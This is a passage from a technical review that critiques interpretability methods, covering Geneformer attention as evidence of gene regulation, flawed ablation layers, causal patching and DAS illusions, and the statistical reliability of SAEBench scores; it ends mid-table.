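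The study also reports that 97 percent of the TRRUST signal survives a control for the correlation between the two genes' expression. That control lowered the association between attention and TRRUST membership only from 0.363 to 0.353. This result is compatible with the 76 percent loss, which comes from controlling for properties of each gene separately.

If attention is high whenever both genes vary a lot, and TRRUST mostly lists genes that vary a lot, then removing the correlation between two genes would leave the agreement between attention and TRRUST intact, while removing each gene's variance would destroy it. The two percentages may also come from different layers. The 76 percent is from layer 13, while a blog post about the study, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, places the 97 percent at layer 15.

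This result fits poorly with the study's title, which states that attention captures co-expression. If co-expression explained the signal, controlling for it should have removed much more than 3 percent. Kendiukhov concedes in the supplement that properties of single genes are the main confounder. "Attention captures which genes are variable and highly expressed" would be a more accurate title, at least for Geneformer.

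He also made a similar comparison by matching genes. For each gene that responded, he looked for five that didn't but had similar average expression, variance and detection rate, which left 59,153 pairs. Variance can do little to separate the matched groups, so any predictive power attention still has should come from something other than variance. Attention's AUROC on these pairs was 0.609, against 0.574 for correlation, but adding attention to the simple features again didn't improve prediction.

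Those two results are hard to reconcile. An AUROC of 0.609 is too high to call "near chance", as a figure caption does, and if the matching worked, some of that signal should have shown up as a gain. Perhaps the matching was imperfect, or the regression may have missed a real signal because it pools all the silenced genes and fits one coefficient for attention. If some silenced genes have far larger attention weights than others, that difference could hide a useful ranking within each gene's own list. Converting the weights to ranks for each silenced gene before fitting would test this explanation, which is the best remaining reason to think that attention might contain a little information about specific pairs.

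### Ablation, and the layer problem

Unlike the checks so far, ablation changes the model by switching off part of it. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each one's attention matched TRRUST, set the output of the top heads to zero, and recalculated the AUROC against the CRISPRi screen. If the model depends on these "regulatory" heads, the score should drop.

Removing even the 50 heads closest to known biology didn't significantly lower the model's performance, while removing 20 random heads did lower it. The blog post presents this as a stronger result than the usual finding that many heads are dispensable, because here the heads closest to known biology appeared to be the most dispensable.

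A null result like this means little if the ablation did nothing, for instance because a head's output was already close to zero. He therefore added a fidelity check, which measures how much an intervention changes the model's internal states and output. All six interventions he checked changed them. Altering ten regulatory heads changed the output 23 times as much as altering ten random ones.

The flaw is the layer at which he measured the score. A transformer computes its layers in order, so nothing done in layer 14 can change the attention in layer 13. The methods section doesn't name the layer measured in the ablation tests, but the starting score is 0.704, which matches layer 13's score and not layer 15's (0.743). The individual results also fit layer 13 almost perfectly.

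| Part switched off | Position | Fall in AUROC | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 heads closest to TRRUST | Probably mostly late layers | 0.0003 | No |
| 50 heads closest to TRRUST | Probably mostly late layers | 0.0021 | No |
| 10 random heads | All layers | 0.0029 | Yes |
| 20 random heads | All layers | 0.0071 | Yes |
| 50 random heads | All layers | 0.0002 | No |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | After layer 13 | 0.0000 | No p-value given |
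| MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | After layer 13's attention | 0.0000 | No p-value given |
| MLP in layer 8 | Before layer 13 | 0.0053 | Yes |

Switching off an entire layer of heads should change an average over 280 genes at least in the fourth decimal place, but it changed nothing. The missing p-value would be expected if all 280 scores were identical, because a paired test would then have no differences to rank. Another set of ten heads was chosen partly by how well their layer predicted the screen, which favours late layers, and it also gave exactly 0.0000.

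The same flaw probably explains why random heads seemed to matter more than the heads closest to TRRUST. About 14 of every 20 random heads would fall in layers before 13, where they can affect the score. Attention matches TRRUST best in late layers, so the heads closest to TRRUST probably cluster there, where many of them could not have affected the score. Random draws also vary a good deal, and removing 50 random heads had less effect than removing 10.

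The fidelity check couldn't detect this, because it measured the model's hidden states and final output, and the score depends on neither. Heads near the end of the model should have a large effect on the output, so the factor of 23 also suggests that the regulatory heads are late. A useful fidelity check has to measure something between the intervention and the score, in this case the attention map in layer 13.

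Even with the right layer, the test would show only whether one attention map depends on earlier heads. The score measures how well the map agrees with the screen, not how well Geneformer predicts anything. To find out whether Geneformer uses its regulatory heads, one would have it predict the effect of silencing a gene, then switch off those heads and see whether the predictions get worse. The comparison should use many random draws of heads from the same layers. Kendiukhov removed heads together, which at least avoids a bias he found in tests of one component at a time.

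The ablation results should therefore be set aside, since they don't show whether regulatory heads matter. The incremental-value test is unaffected because it doesn't intervene in the model.

### Other cells and gene activation

A result from one cell line could be specific to that line, so Kendiukhov repeated the comparison in RPE1 retinal cells, T cells, neurons grown from stem cells, and K562 cells in which the experimenters turned genes up instead of down (CRISPRa). The table gives attention's AUROC minus correlation's.

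| Cells and technique | Perturbed genes | Layer 13 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562, silencing | 280 | +0.001 | +0.040 |
| RPE1, silencing | 1,167 | +0.036 | +0.090 |
| K562, activation | 77 | −0.106 | Not given |
| T cells, silencing | 7 | −0.003 | +0.029 |
| Neurons, silencing | 7 | Not given | +0.058 |

Attention outperforms correlation in RPE1, does worse under activation, and ties in K562 at layer 13. The study's main comparison uses layer 13 for K562 but layer 15 for RPE1, which exaggerates the difference between the two cell lines. At layer 15, attention outperforms correlation in both. The author chose layer 15 in all five rounds of cross-validation, each time selecting the best layer on four fifths of the silenced genes and testing it on the rest.

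The study also reports an average lead for attention of +0.060 in K562, with an interval of +0.040 to +0.080, but doesn't say which layer this refers to. The interval can't describe the tie at layer 13 and doesn't match layer 15, where the average is +0.040, so it presumably comes from another layer or another way of scoring. The layer numbers are also unreliable, since some of the supplement's tables run from 0 to 17 while other results mention a layer 18, which can't exist in an 18-layer model numbered from 0. The safest reading is that attention and correlation are close in K562 and that which one leads depends on the layer.

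Attention's lead in RPE1 is also less stable than it looks. The RPE1 test had included extra genes, so Kendiukhov reran it with only the 2,000 most variable ones, as in K562. For the 418 silenced genes that remained, attention went from 0.024 behind correlation to 0.168 ahead. He reads this as evidence that the extra genes hadn't created attention's advantage. But for those 418 genes, attention had no advantage until he removed the extra genes, and it gained one mostly because correlation did much worse. A comparison whose winner depends on which genes are included is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

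The blog post argues that the changing relationship between attention and correlation is a positive sign, because a mere copy of co-expression would perform like co-expression everywhere. This is a fair argument against the copy theory, but it doesn't support the regulation theory, because the simple baselines outperformed attention again in RPE1. Variance scored 0.866, compared with 0.747 for attention. The three simple features together reached 0.942, and adding attention raised that by 0.0001. On TRRUST, removing expression with a flexible model eliminated 88 percent of attention's lead over guessing.

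These checks on perturbation data all concern Geneformer. The evidence on scGPT comes mainly from comparing its attention with databases, and in brain cells its attention scored about 0.5. But GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, two established algorithms for inferring regulatory networks, scored only 0.523 and 0.526 in that tissue, so the brain test could hardly have distinguished a good method from a bad one. How scGPT's attention would perform in the incremental-value test is unknown.

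### CSSI, the proposed remedy

Kendiukhov is the study's only author, and it also promotes a method of his own, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI). The idea is that pooling different kinds of cells dilutes relationships that exist in only one kind. If a regulatory link has strength $\rho_1$ in $n_1$ of $N$ cells and is absent in the rest, the pooled strength is roughly

$$\rho_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1 .$$

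A link of strength 0.5 in 200 of 1,000 cells would shrink to 0.1. CSSI sorts the cells into clusters, scores every pair of genes within each cluster, and then takes each pair's highest or average score.

The problem it addresses may be smaller than it sounds. As the number of kidney cells rose from 200 to 1,000, scGPT's lists of top-ranked pairs matched TRRUST less well in all nine runs. But there were only 51 true pairs among about 3.7 million, so the match was close to zero throughout. The AUROC of the same attention scores rose from 0.86 with 200 cells to 0.93 with 3,000. That is very high for attention, but there is no simple baseline to compare it with.

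CSSI is reported to improve recovery of known links by a factor of up to 1.85, which the main text attributes to brain data. The only matching figure in the supplement's tables comes from a simulation of 600 cells in six states, where CSSI received the correct cell states as input and raised the F1 score from 0.486 to 0.900. With real blood-cell data, the factor was 1.16, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. On Geneformer's real attention in brain cells, the best version of CSSI for each layer raised the AUROC by at most 0.060, in a weak layer, and did not raise it in layer 13, the strongest. The methods section also describes CSSI as working on correlations within each cluster rather than on attention.

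Sorting cells by type before looking for regulation is sensible, and random clusters gave no false improvement. But the 1.85 figure shouldn't be quoted as a result for attention maps, and no one has shown that CSSI passes the incremental-value test its author recommends.

### Layers and individual transcription factors

The strongest evidence for attention is that different layers match different kinds of biology, even though nobody trained Geneformer to separate them. Agreement with STRING, the database of protein links, was highest in the first layer, at 0.640, compared with 0.562 for correlation. Agreement with TRRUST peaked at 0.750 in layer 15, compared with 0.649 for correlation.

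The pattern is less regular than "proteins early, regulation late." In the second layer, the STRING score drops to 0.517 and the TRRUST score is already 0.691. The STRING score then varies between about 0.48 and 0.57. In brain cells, layer 15 reached only 0.631. Still, the overall trends are statistically significant, and attention's advantage over correlation on TRRUST is not small. Nobody has shown how much of the 0.750 would remain after the control for single-gene properties that removed most of layer 13's signal.

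Kendiukhov also reports a robust signal for 7 of 18 transcription factors, so rejecting attention entirely would go too far.

| Transcription factor | Known targets in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LEF1 | 1 | 0.997 |
| KLF1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| PPARG | 10 | 0.900 |
| FOXA1 | 2 | 0.874 |
| MAL | 1 | 0.860 |
| EGR1 | 9 | 0.852 |
| GATA1 | 18 | 0.842 |

When a transcription factor has only one known target, its AUROC reflects only where that gene ranks in a list of about 2,000. Only PPARG, EGR1 and GATA1 have enough targets for the score to mean much, and their scores are good. But it isn't clear that the scores come from attention. One part of the supplement says they do, while its overview lists the analysis that produced them as based on correlation. If the overview is right, the seven successes are results for correlation, the rival method.

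### Central Dogma Transformer II

Geneformer was trained on undisturbed cells, which do little to make a model learn causes, so a model built differently might do better. In *Central Dogma Transformer II*, Ota (2026) trained a transformer directly on a CRISPRi screen in K562 cells and gave each attention mechanism a biological role: one relates positions in the DNA, one relates genes to one another, and one passes information from the DNA around the silenced site to the genes. *Central Dogma Transformer III* (2026) extends the design to proteins.

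In one test, Ota excluded from the training data the cells in which GFI1B, a gene that regulates blood-cell development, was silenced. He ranked 2,361 genes by their attention from GFI1B and, separately, by how much they changed when GFI1B was silenced. The two top-100 lists shared 28 genes. Random lists would share $100 \times 100/2361 \approx 4.2$ on average, so the overlap was 6.6 times the level expected by chance ($p \approx 10^{-17}$).

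That rules out chance, but chance was never the main rival. Ota compares the overlap only with random lists, not with a ranking by variance or average expression, and those baselines did very well in the same cell line in Kendiukhov's tests. There is a specific reason to expect them to do well here too. The measured change is

$$\log_2\frac{\text{expression in the cell} + 1}{\text{average in control cells} + 1} ,$$

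so a gene with a control average of 0.1 can fall by at most 0.14, while one with an average of 7 can fall by 3. Highly expressed genes will tend to fill the experimental list whichever gene the experimenter silences. The model also trained on the responses of all 2,361 genes to other perturbations, so it had every opportunity to learn which ones usually respond. Ota describes the recovery as unsupervised, which is true only in the sense that no one gave the model a list of GFI1B's targets.

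Ota's gradient analysis has a similar weakness. It measures how strongly each input gene influences the predictions, and these scores correlate at 0.82 with the measured effects, averaged over five held-out genes. But the effect size is the average absolute change across cells, so noisy genes rank high with or without a real effect. A gene that goes up by 1 in half the cells and down by 1 in the other half has an average change of zero but counts as having an effect of 1. When Ota instead set a gene's expression to zero in the model and compared the predicted changes with the experiment, the correlation was about 0.07. He plausibly attributes this to the input being far outside the training data, but the most direct test of cause and effect still failed.

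Ota, who has founded a company to develop applications of the model, argues that its value lies in making regulation visible rather than in ranking higher on a shared task. A map still needs evidence that it is specific to the gene in question. A simple check would be to repeat the overlap comparison with an unrelated gene's attention row. If that row also shares about 28 genes with GFI1B's experimental list, the map shows genes that respond to any perturbation.

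## When the intervention itself misleads

Ota's most direct test set a gene's expression to zero, far outside the training data, so the test may have failed because of the intervention rather than what the model had learned. Most causal scores depend on interventions of this kind. Researchers draw conclusions from how the output responds when they switch off a head, patch an edge or swap a direction, and those conclusions can be wrong even when the software works correctly.

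### Components that back each other up

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both supply the name that a model needs. Switching off either one lowers the model's score by only 0.1, because the other still supplies the name. Switching off both lowers it by 1.0. Testing one head at a time therefore gives two effects that sum to 0.2, leaving 0.8 unexplained. A third head with an independent effect of 0.2 would rank above both A and B, although the pair matters far more.

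The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the joint effect by averaging over every order in which one could remove the heads. Removing A first causes a drop of 0.1, and removing it after B causes a drop of 0.9, so its Shapley value is 0.5. B's is the same, and the two sum to the joint effect of 1.0. The right measure of A's importance depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to remove only A should expect a drop of 0.1, but 0.5 is the better guide to which heads belong in an explanation. Computing the Shapley value exactly requires testing all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ heads, so for a large model one can only estimate it from a sample.

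Kendiukhov gives a formula for the difference between the two measures. If $m_i$ is the effect of changing component $i$ alone and $\phi_i$ is its Shapley value, then, apart from noise,

$$m_i - \phi_i = -\sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} \frac{\mu(S)}{|S|} ,$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the part of group $S$'s joint effect that no smaller group accounts for. For A and B it is 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. Half of this belongs to each head, so testing A alone understates it by 0.4. The error can also go the other way. If B only passes on what A produces, removing either one costs 1.0, the single effects sum to 2.0, and each is too high by 0.5.

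To see how large such errors are in practice, he compared the total effect TE of changing all the components with the sum of their single effects, in 16 pairs of runs on single-cell models. The measure is a cautious lower bound on the mismatch:

$$A = \max\bigl(0,\ |R| - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}(R)\bigr), \qquad R = \mathrm{TE} - \sum_i m_i .$$

Because the bound subtracts 1.96 standard errors, it is positive only when noise is an unlikely explanation. It was positive in 10 of the 16 run-pairs, and the median ratio of the bound to the total effect was 0.725. That is a large mismatch, but the ratio can also be high because the total effect is small, such as when components push in opposite directions. A bound of zero doesn't rule out interactions, since the residual from a pair of backups can cancel the residual from a pair in series. The sample covers only three tissues, and he did not test language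 models.

He also computed ranking certificates. A pair of components gets one if the difference between their single effects is too large for interactions of an assumed strength to reverse their order. At the lowest strength he reports, 6.7 percent of pairs were certified on average, and at three times that strength only 0.3 percent were. Single effects alone can therefore guarantee the order of very few pairs at these strengths, although uncertified pairs may still be in the right order.

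### Why exact patching lost to its own approximation

Interactions could explain why, in one MIB result, exact patching did worse than an approximation of it. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, exact patching of every edge had a CMD of 0.49, where 0 is perfect and a random circuit gets 0.72. Plain EAP, which only estimates the same effects from gradients, got 0.15. Both figures were almost the same on the private test set, so the choice of test questions doesn't explain the gap.

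Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for exact patching's poor score on the planted circuit. They ran it on fewer examples, and it changes one edge at a time, whereas the circuit test changes many at once.

The second explanation has a problem, which is that plain EAP also treats each edge as if it were alone. The two backup heads show why this matters. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the heads, from 0 (off) to 1 (on). The score

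$$f(a,b) = 0.9a + 0.9b - 0.8ab$$

reproduces all the costs in the example. With both heads on, the gradient with respect to $a$ is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so a gradient method underestimates A exactly as much as patching does. If both heads instead fade out together, the gradient at strength $t$ is $0.9 - 0.8t$, which averages 0.5, the Shapley value. EAP-IG-inputs does something like this, because moving the input gradually from one prompt to the other changes all the activations together. Its CMD was 0.02. Interactions could therefore explain why exact patching lost to EAP-IG-inputs, but they hardly explain why it lost to plain EAP.

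A shortage of examples would explain that comparison better, though not perfectly. On CPR the order reverses, with exact patching scoring 1.21 and plain EAP 0.26, slightly below a random circuit's 0.28. Noise from a small sample should have hurt both of exact patching's scores, although perhaps not equally, since CMD ranks edges by absolute size and CPR keeps their signs. Running plain EAP on the same few examples would be a simple test. If its CMD also rose to about 0.5, the number of examples would be the main cause. Until then, the result is not good evidence that gradients are better than the effects they approximate.

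### What to put in place of an activation

Every ablation or patch needs a replacement value, and the choice of value changes what the experiment measures. Suppose a head outputs 10 when the first of two names is repeated and 8 when the second is repeated.

- **Zero** removes the difference between 10 and 8, but also the 8 or more that later layers always receive. The model may break for that reason alone.
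- **The average**, 9, removes the information and keeps the constant part, but the head never actually outputs 9.
- **A counterfactual value**, 8, does occur in the model, and measures only the difference between the two prompts.
- **A learned value**, also called an optimal ablation, is a fixed replacement that does as little harm as possible. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues started from the average and adjusted it by gradient descent to keep the model's loss low.

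They ran plain EAP with the last three. The table shows its scores on the planted IOI circuit and on IOI in two ordinary models.

| Replacement in EAP | Planted circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 (CPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Learned | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The counterfactual version leads in GPT-2 because it searches with the same replacement value as the test. But using the same value doesn't guarantee a good score, since the counterfactual version did worst on CPR in Qwen-2.5. The learned version kept its lead there on the private test set (0.75), while the average version fell to 0.34.

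The choice of counterfactual prompt matters too. In one of MIB's IOI prompts, Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail. For the circuit track, the counterfactual has a third person, Bob, offer the nail, so neither Nick nor John is the right answer. A head that promotes every name mentioned at the start would behave the same way on both prompts, so patching would leave it out of the circuit, even though zeroing it could easily make the model answer wrongly. If John offered the nail instead, the patch would push the model towards Nick as well as removing the support for John. A method's lead is more convincing if it holds when the replacement value changes, since neither counterfactual is the correct one.

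### Directions that wake a dormant pathway

Patching a direction instead of a whole component can produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network with three hidden neurons. Neurons 1 and 3 copy the input, and neuron 2 is always zero. The output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2, and neuron 1 has no effect on it, so the input normally affects the output only through neuron 3. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

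Now suppose an experimenter patches the direction that weights neurons 1 and 2 equally, copying its value from the run on 5 into the run on 1. The sum of the two neurons has to rise from 1 to 5, and the patch divides this increase equally, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching neuron 3 would give. But the information came from neuron 1, which doesn't affect the output, and reached the output through neuron 2, which is inactive on every real input. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input to the output.

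Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first removes the part of the direction that nothing downstream reads and patches only the rest. Here that leaves neuron 2. Its value is zero on both inputs, so the patch does nothing, which exposes the illusion. The second compares how much the two parts vary across real inputs, and here only neuron 1 varies.

Dormant pathways might also explain why, in published results, a learned part of an activation vector sometimes changes the output more than the whole vector does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Makelov and colleagues attribute one such case to a dormant pathway.

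Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the interpretation in a 2024 reply. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses parts of the activation space that later layers ignore. A small change to the toy network supports this. If neuron 2 also copied the input and the output equalled neuron 2, the same direction would still include the unread neuron 1, but it would pass the first check because patching neuron 2 alone would have the full effect. An unread part is therefore harmless by itself. The problem in the original network is that the direction's other part is dormant, and the reply's general point doesn't solve that problem.

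### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz use the fact that when an activation vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole vector. The toy network is linear, so the sum is exact. Patching neuron 3 moves the output by 4, and so does patching the illusory direction. Patching the third direction, along which neurons 1 and 2 change in opposite ways, moves it by −4. The total is 4, which matches the effect of patching the whole vector, but patching only the first two directions together would move the output by 8.

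Patching a learned part of a vector can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole vector whenever the rest of the vector has an opposing effect. The larger effect doesn't show that the part isolates a concept more cleanly. The usual DAS training loss also favors such parts, because it keeps falling as the effect grows. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS to learn a direction for the sentiment of film reviews in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching that direction moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole state. When they changed only the loss, so that it targeted the effect of the whole input, the result was close to that effect in fourteen models.

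This changes how we should interpret DAS's success on CausalGym, where it had the largest effect of the methods compared. Its median score was two to three times that of swapping the whole vector, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the lead to this kind of excess.

MIB's variable track is less exposed to this problem because it mostly counts correct answers instead of measuring the size of an effect. On this track, swapping part of a vector should sometimes score higher than swapping all of it. Swapping the whole vector transfers an answer's letter along with its position, so it should fail a test that requires only the position to change. But counting answers can also hide an excessive effect, since pushing the model further after its answer has flipped doesn't change the score.

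*Parasite Features* describes a related problem that a search for dormant pathways could miss. Suppose one neuron in a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but the rest of the model never uses it. A separate direction, which the model does use, makes the next verb singular or plural. A learned map can join the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The model then seems to choose the verb's number by gender, although it never does this on its own. Sutter and colleagues found such combinations in networks trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. Addition is one of MIB's tasks, so even a high score for the carry would need further checks.

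### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Non-linear maps make this much worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any network passes the interchange test for almost any algorithm that solves its task. The theorem assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that in each layer, every possible output can be reached from some activation. It also assumes that the network solves the task and is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

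If every input produces a unique activation vector, a sufficiently flexible function can identify the input from that vector, compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse function can return an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map does all the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and produce the output.

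This proves only that such maps exist, so the team also tried to train them. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for IOI with one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's actual ability more closely, but even they sometimes scored higher than the model.

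In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, no map got far above 50 percent for an algorithm that first stores a copy of one object, probably because the maps were too small. Accuracy was also low when the IOI test used names that were not in the map's training data.

In their reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem, and even that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the map. A map that works only for familiar names does not capture a general rule for handling names. The reply is convincing, but it makes the case for an explanation depend more on the choice of test inputs than on the interchange score. An ordinary held-out set isn't enough, because the maps on random models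 did generalise to new sentences.

The other obvious remedy is to restrict maps to linear ones. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, whereas Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models encode some information non-linearly. If Sutter and colleagues are right, a linear method will miss real variables, but without the restriction a high score means little by itself.

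### Did the shared task's winners find real variables?

This concern applies to the two non-linear versions of DAS that won the variable track of the 2025 shared task, especially to their large gains on the RAVEL questions about cities.

The details make extreme overfitting less likely. Arad and colleagues report that the more flexible version used its extra MLP only during training, so the map in the final test may be much simpler than the one in the theorem. The version without the MLP did equally well on RAVEL, so the extra flexibility didn't help there. The more flexible version also did no better than ordinary DAS on the carry in addition, although a map that could fit anything should have. These results don't prove that the country variable is in the model. A featurizer could still learn facts about individual cities from its training examples, and *Parasite Features* shows that even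 linear maps can create false variables.

Four controls would largely settle the matter:

1. **New cities.** The test should use cities that never appeared in the featurizer's training data. MIB's private IOI test already uses new names, but the team submitted no results for IOI.
2. **A random model.** The same featurizer should be trained on Llama-3.1 with random weights. A high score there would have to come from the featurizer.
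3. **Random labels.** Each city gets an arbitrary country, in the manner of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. If Paris belongs to Japan in this scheme, and the featurizer can still make the swaps come out "right", it is memorising.
4. **A false algorithm.** For addition, the program could carry a one whenever the last digits sum to 8 or more. A featurizer that does as well with this rule as with the real one hasn't shown that the model carries digits.

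Ordinary DAS should go through the same controls with the same amount of training data. If the non-linear version led by 12 points on the real task and by 10 points with random labels, most of its lead would reflect a greater ability to memorise. If it led by 12 points on new cities and had no lead on the other three controls, the simplest explanation would be that it had found more of what the model uses.

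## Whether a score can tell methods apart

A 12-point lead needs explaining only if the score wouldn't vary that much by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked this for *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard test suite for SAEs. Chanin also co-wrote the SAEBench paper. SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, but his three checks would suit any benchmark.

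He audited six of its tests. Two of them, sparse probing and sae-probes, train a probe on only $k$ of the SAE's features. In autointerp, one language model labels features, and another uses the labels to predict which texts activate them. RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one fact about a city without changing others.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a biased probe. If all the doctors in the training data are men and everyone else is a woman, a probe for doctors can rely on gender. The test removes the $N$ features most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to this bias returns. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several professions, removes the $N$ features that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others.

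### Repeating the score with new seeds

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. Only the seed changed, which fixes a test's random choices, such as which examples it draws. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise.

Suppose a researcher runs a test once on each of two SAEs. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent scores has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known, 95 percent of chance differences would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Five runs give only an estimate $s$, which may be too low, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The minimum reliable difference is then

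$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

For sparse probing with one feature, $s$ is 0.009, so the threshold is 0.035. If one SAE scores 0.72 and another 0.74, the difference is too small for this test to tell them apart.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, leaving other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
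| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

At TPP's default setting of ten features, the threshold is larger than the average score.

Averaging over $S$ seeds for each SAE lowers the threshold to $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ now has $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. That gives $2.27\,s$ for three seeds and $1.46\,s$ for five. Chanin states 1.6 and 1.0, which is what the formula gives without the factor $\sqrt{2}$. For sparse probing with three seeds, the correct threshold is 0.020, not 0.014.

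These thresholds don't carry over safely to other SAEs. Chanin says the standard deviation varies up to about twofold between the four SAEs he tested, but his tables show a much wider range for SCR with 500 features removed, from 0.007 on a Llama SAE to 0.060 on a GPT-2 one. The formula also assumes a single comparison, so someone who tests ten SAEs and reports the best is more likely to find a lead this large by chance.

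### Following the score through training

A useful score should rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. Two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest feature activations in each batch. The other two were Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one and train each to reconstruct the activations on its own.

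Scores on the probing tests and autointerp rose throughout, but SCR and TPP scores fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more features removed. With the default of ten removed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, while TPP rose for all four.

TPP's pattern may have a harmless explanation. If training concentrates each profession in fewer features, removing ten of them does more precise damage, while removing 500 also takes out features that the other professions need. The score would then rise at small $N$ and fall at large $N$. But then a higher score at 500 wouldn't indicate a better SAE, although people read it that way.

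Most research on SAEs compares close variants, so Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He trained each variant from three seeds and scored each run at nine checkpoints. For each of 34 scores, he calculated how much of the variation came from the variant, the seed and the checkpoint. The variant's share exceeded 20 percent in fewer than one in a thousand simulations of pure noise.

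Only 7 of the 34 scores passed that mark. Four are basic measures, mostly of reconstruction. The other three are sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's score for leaving other facts unchanged.

Even seven may be too high a count, because the simulation treats all 108 values of a score as independent, although the nine checkpoints from one training run share that run's random variation. For the RAVEL score, the training seed accounted for 26 percent of the variation and the variant for 25 percent. The ranking of the four variants also differed considerably across the three seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Rankings on the two sae-probes scores were more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 for each.

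### Building activations from known features

Seeds and training curves can't show whether a score measures the right thing. That requires knowing the true features, which nobody does for a real language model. *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin also co-wrote, gets around this by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features:

1. Each feature gets a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. There isn't room for all of them to be perpendicular, so the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.
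2. For each activation, the generator draws which features are on. The base rates run from 40 percent for the commonest feature to 0.05 percent for the rarest, and weak correlations link some of them.
3. Two thirds of the features form 128 family trees. A feature can be on only if its parent is, and siblings exclude each other. "Golden retriever" would require "dog" and rule out "poodle".
4. Each feature that is on gets a random strength, typically between 4 and 5, which also depends on its parent's strength.

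The activation is the sum of these directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b ,$$

where $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $c_i$ its strength, which is zero for most features. About 34 are on at a time.

The SAEs receive only the sums as input. Each has 4,096 features, too few to recover everything. Two measures describe how well they do. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each SAE direction to a different true direction so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity across pairs. F1 measures how well each SAE feature detects its closest true feature.

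Reconstruction was a poor guide to either measure. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to explain what the earlier choices left over, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the team put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed even better and recovered even less, apparently because they exploited accidental overlaps between directions. So the basic scores that best separated the Matryoshka variants can favour an SAE that recovers the features poorly.

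### Comparing the scores with the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, with five architectures and seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three of the tests. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's scores and the SAEs' MCC. The columns are for 1, 4 and 16 features in the probing test, and for 10, 100 and 500 removed features in the other two tests.

| Test | Fewest | Middle | Most |
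|---|---|---|---|
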